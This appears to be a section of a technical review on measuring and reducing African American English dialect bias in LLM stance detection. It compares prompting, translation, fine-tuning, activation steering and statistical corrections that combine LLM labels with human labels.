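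Kondapally and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that the same meaning can appear in different dialects, and added "Do not let dialect influence your evaluation." They report in the main text that the instruction reduced bias when the model rated two tweets side by side, but in a figure caption they describe small, mixed changes that did not consistently carry over to side-by-side ratings. The effect is hard to judge partly because Llama's ratings were already unstable. Their consistency ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 depending on the trait and dialect, where 1 means that repeated runs always gave the same score. A small change after rewording the prompt could therefore easily be noise.

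The closest test for stance detection concerns tone. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* sorts tweets by tone (positive, neutral or negative), takes the standard deviation of the recalls for the different stances within each group, and averages the three results to measure the model's tone bias. P-Stance has only two stances, so the standard deviation is half the difference between their recalls. GPT-3.5 scored 23.7 on P-Stance, which means its recalls for "favour" and "against" differed by about 47 points on average across the tone groups. The same version of GPT-3.5 had an average dialect gap of only 0.04 on P-Stance.

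Warning the model that sentiment is a misleading cue barely changed the score, from 23.7 to 23.5 for GPT-3.5 and from 23.4 to 24.9 for Llama 2 70B. On SemEval-2016, adding four examples with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt cut GPT-3.5's tone bias from 27.1 to 18.1 but raised Llama's from 17.8 to 27.5. A prompt that reduces bias in one model therefore needs to be tested separately on others.

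### Translating the tweet first

Software can also translate each AAE tweet into SAE before the model labels it. This requires no access to the model's weights, and a good translation can clarify an idiom. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3 turned "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" into "Retweet if you like this!", which is what the writer meant.

But the translator can make the same mistakes as the classifier. If it cancels out the negatives in "Can't nobody tell me Trump ain't for us", it will produce a fluent SAE sentence with the opposite stance, and nobody who sees only the translation will notice. Suppose a model's recall is 0.80 in SAE and 0.77 in AAE, and the translator reverses the stance of 5% of AAE tweets. Recall on the translated tweets is then

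0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

so the translation has gained nothing. Agreement between the dialects would be a useless measure of success here, because the model would see SAE in both cases.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* argues that translation erases the dialect and leaves the model's bias against it in place. This objection matters most when a system writes back to the user or edits the user's text. In stance detection, the label is the only output, so in practice translation can be judged by whether it makes the label more accurate. A cautious analyst could label both the original and the translation of each tweet, then send tweets with conflicting labels to an AAE speaker.

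### Retraining the model

Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of their pairs of tweets, using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their method, counterfactual fine-tuning, trains a model to give the same answer to two versions of a text that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer. They used the score that Llama had given the SAE tweet when it appeared alone as the correct answer for both versions.

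When the model rated tweets alone, the condition closest to an ordinary stance prompt, fine-tuning narrowed the gaps on laziness, unsophistication and incoherence but widened them on intelligence, determination, articulation, sophistication, aggression and rudeness. Of these traits, aggression is the most relevant to stance. In side-by-side ratings, fine-tuning narrowed four gaps and widened eight. The paper's introduction contradicts its results section by listing intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved.

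Fine-tuning also cut the model's refusal rate from 42% to 5% on AAE tweets and from 39% to 3% on SAE tweets. The scores before and after training therefore cover different sets of tweets, which may account for some of the change. Another weakness is that a model trained to copy its own SAE answers learns to repeat any mistakes in them. Human labels would be a better training target for stance.

Earlier work on toxicity classifiers had more success by changing the training data. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on the larger of the two toxicity datasets, which had about 86,000 tweets after they removed spam. A standard classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of the harmless AAE tweets.

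- Training it alongside a second model that saw only the dialect scores, so that the main model had less reason to rely on dialect, reduced this to 16.1%.
- Training only on the third of the tweets that a model found hardest reduced it to 13.7%.
- Correcting suspect labels reduced it to 12.7%. GPT-3 translated the AAE tweets labelled toxic, and if a classifier judged the translation harmless, the researchers changed the original tweet's label. This affected 954 of 8,260 tweets.

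The researchers checked 50 of the corrected labels by hand and agreed with 84% of them. Correcting the labels also narrowed the gap on tweets from people who had reported their race. The standard classifier flagged 12.6% of African American participants' tweets and 7.2% of white participants' tweets, compared with 10.6% and 6.9% after the correction. Training on the hardest tweets had worked well on AAE but left this gap almost unchanged, at 5.3 points. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 translations to correct labels in practice, and recommend human-written pairs and annotators who speak AAE.

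Another approach is to teach the classifier to recognise AAE, so that it can separate the dialect from offensive content. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained a model to detect offensive posts and, as a side task, AAE. Its F1 for offensiveness rose from 0.787 to 0.808 on AAE posts and fell slightly, from 0.854 to 0.851, on the others. It still wrongly flagged 35% of inoffensive AAE posts, compared with 19% of other inoffensive posts.

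The improvement may not be due to the dialect task. When Spliethöver and colleagues instead trained the model on offensiveness detection and four related tasks, such as judging whether a post was lewd, F1 on AAE posts reached 0.816. Adding AAE detection to those five tasks lowered it to 0.806.

Both approaches change how a classifier learns from labelled examples, so for stance detection they apply only to fine-tuned models, not to zero-shot LLMs.

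### Steering the model's activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal computations while it runs, without retraining it. At each of its layers, an LLM represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a version for dialect that works as follows:

1. The researchers ran 7,000 AAE tweets and their SAE translations through a model. At each layer, they subtracted the SAE hidden state from the AAE one and averaged the differences. Scaled to length 1, this average is the layer's "dialect direction", v.
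2. To find the layers that mattered, they added noise to the model's representation of AAE words, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time. They chose the four layers where restoring them did most to make the model prefer an AAE ending after an AAE beginning.
3. When the model processed new text, they added the dialect direction at those four layers:

new hidden state = old hidden state + β × w × v

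Here w is larger for layers that had more effect in the second step, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β for each model using separate data. The table shows how often the models gave both versions of a tweet the same sentiment label in a test on 2,000 pairs.

| Model | Unchanged | Instruction | Four examples | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
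| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Steering worked best for every model, raising agreement by 0.04 to 0.14. The best models still changed their label on 14% of the pairs, and the DeepSeek model on 37%.

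The side effects were mostly small. Scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test changed by at most 2.5 points, within the margin of error. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose by less than 5% on SAE for five of the models but by 19% for Phi-3. Too much steering does real damage; at the highest strength, Phi-4 chose the SAE ending after an SAE beginning only 68% of the time, down from 89%.

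Steering made the models more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because the test did not compare their sentiment labels with human ones. A model that labelled every tweet "negative" would score 1 for agreement. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so only the developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude can use it on them.

### Debiasing methods built for stance

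Two methods target stance detection directly, but neither study tested dialect. In the first, from *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, an LLM labels a tweet and explains its reasoning, then a small RoBERTa model uses the tweet, label and explanation to assign a final label. The researchers trained this calibration model on human-labelled tweets and on altered copies written by GPT-3.5. Some copies reverse the stance. Others keep it but change the wording and tone, which teaches the model not to decide the label by tone alone.

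On P-Stance, calibration reduced GPT-3.5's tone bias from 23.7 to 16.0 and raised F1 from 81.6 to 84.2, but recall for the two stances still differed by about 32 points on average within a tone group. The altered copies mattered most when the target was new. For a politician absent from the training data, calibration raised average F1 from 82.3 to 83.8 with the copies but lowered it to 79.1 without them.

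This method should help if AAE affects stance labels because models treat the dialect as negative. It might also introduce a new bias, since AAE would be as rare in the calibration model's training data as in P-Stance. The method could be extended by adding copies to that data that keep the stance but change the dialect, provided AAE speakers checked them.

The second method is older and is meant for models that ignore the target. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (Yuan, Zhao and Qin, 2022) trains a BERT model with one branch that takes only the tweet as input and another that combines the tweet with the target. To label a new tweet, the model computes a score for each stance from all the branches, then subtracts the score the tweet would get without its target. Suppose the full scores are 2.0 for "against" and 1.2 for "favour",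 while the tweet alone gets 1.5 and 0.2. The differences are 0.5 and 1.0, so the label changes from "against" to "favour".

On the ordinary SemEval-2016 test, F1 rose from 69.2 to 71.5. On tweets about Donald Trump, who was not a target in training, it rose from 28.1 to 40.8. The method failed almost completely on negated targets, where its F1 was 18.0, compared with 17.4 for ordinary BERT.

In principle, the subtraction would remove a dialect effect that pushes every AAE tweet towards "against" regardless of the target. It would not remove an effect that depends on the target, such as an assumption that AAE authors oppose Trump and support Biden, because that effect would be in the branch that combines tweet and target.

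### What an uncorrected gap does to an opinion estimate

Suppose that 80% of the authors in each dialect oppose Trump, with one tweet per author. A model has a recall of 0.88 for "against" and 0.70 for "favour" on AAE tweets, and 0.80 and 0.78 on SAE tweets. If π is the true share of opponents, the share that the model labels "against" is

m = π × (recall for "against") + (1 − π) × (1 − recall for "favour")

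The first term counts opponents whom the model recognises, and the second counts supporters whom it mistakes for opponents.

AAE: 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.764

SAE: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.684

An analyst would report that 76.4% of AAE authors and 68.4% of SAE authors oppose Trump, a false difference of 8 points. Collecting more tweets would only make it look more certain. With 10,000 tweets per dialect, the margin of error on the difference is about ±1.2 points.

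The same errors can also reverse a real difference. If only 70% of the AAE authors opposed Trump, the model would label 70.6% of their tweets "against". They would still appear more opposed to him than the SAE authors, even though their actual rate of opposition would be 10 points lower.

If AAE tweets make up 1.6% of the collection, as in P-Stance, the dialect gap adds only about 0.1 points to the overall total. The total is still far too low, at 68.5% instead of 80%, because the model makes errors in both dialects. The dialect gap matters when someone compares the groups or reports on AAE authors separately.

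If the recalls are known, rearranging the equation gives the true share:

π = (m − (1 − recall for "favour")) / (recall for "against" + recall for "favour" − 1)

AAE: (0.764 − 0.30) / 0.58 = 0.80

SAE: (0.684 − 0.22) / 0.58 = 0.80

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula requires separate recalls for each dialect. If an analyst pooled equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, the pooled recalls would be 0.84 and 0.74, and the corrected estimates would be 86.9% for AAE and 73.1% for SAE, increasing the false difference from 8 points to almost 14.

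To estimate recall for each dialect, the analyst needs human labels for a sample of AAE tweets and a sample of SAE tweets from the collection under study. Recalls from a benchmark are not safe to use instead, because recall depends on the tweets, and P-Stance, for instance, leaves out most of the ambiguous ones.

The correction is only as accurate as those labels. Suppose annotators who don't know AAE misread negative concord and label a fifth of the Trump supporters who write in AAE "against". By their labels, 84% of the AAE authors oppose Trump, and the corrected estimate will be about 84% however many tweets they label. The correction therefore needs annotators who know AAE.

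### Combining LLM labels with human labels

When the human-labelled tweets are a random sample of the collection, there is a more direct correction. Count "against" as 1 and "favour" as 0. The estimate is then

average LLM label over all tweets + average of (human label − LLM label) in the sample

In the AAE example, the model misses opponents in 9.6% of all tweets and labels supporters as opponents in 6.0%. The second term is therefore about 3.6 points, which raises the estimated share of opponents from 76.4% to 80%.

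Prediction-powered inference, a statistical framework from 2023, builds on this idea. It also covers quantities such as regression coefficients, and its confidence intervals remain valid even if the LLM is inaccurate. A later version gives the LLM labels a weight, λ:

average human label + λ × (average LLM label over all tweets − average LLM label in the sample)

The data determine λ. If the LLM labels are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. The table compares the methods on 10,000 AAE tweets, of which a random 400 have human labels. The estimates shown are expected values.

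| Method | Estimated share against Trump | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels only | 76.4% | ±0.8 points |
| Human labels only | 80.0% | ±3.9 points |
| Formula with recalls from the sample | 80.0% | ±6.2 points |
| LLM labels plus average difference | 80.0% | ±3.9 points |
| Weighted version, λ = 0.51 | 80.0% | ±3.3 points |

With the weighted version, 400 human labels combined with the LLM are only about as informative as 560 human labels without it. The recall formula does worse than the human labels alone because it ignores the share of opponents in the sample. It is more useful when the sample is chosen to contain equal numbers of supporters and opponents, since that share then gives no information about the population.

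With 400 human labels in each dialect, the weighted version would estimate the difference between the dialects to within about 5 points, which is enough to show that the 8-point difference is false. Estimating it to within 2 points would take well over 2,000 labels per dialect.

Design-based supervised learning, also from 2023, is convenient when one group is rare. The analyst decides in advance how likely annotators are to read each tweet, and can make that probability higher for AAE. In the simplest form, a tweet that they read gets the value

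LLM label + (human label − LLM label) / probability of being read

and every other tweet keeps its LLM label. If annotators read one AAE tweet in ten, each error they find counts ten times, to represent the errors they did not see. The analyst can then use these values in an average or a regression. A related method, confidence-driven inference, sends annotators more of the tweets on which the LLM is unsure. If the LLM is confident and wrong about AAE, however, few of those errors will reach them, and the estimate for AAE authors will be less precise.

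All these methods correct the estimate for whichever tweets the analyst has grouped as AAE. If the 2016 classifier chose those tweets, its errors in labelling dialect remain in the result. The methods also don't change individual stance labels, so a dataset that lists users by stance would still have the same AAE authors under the wrong stance.
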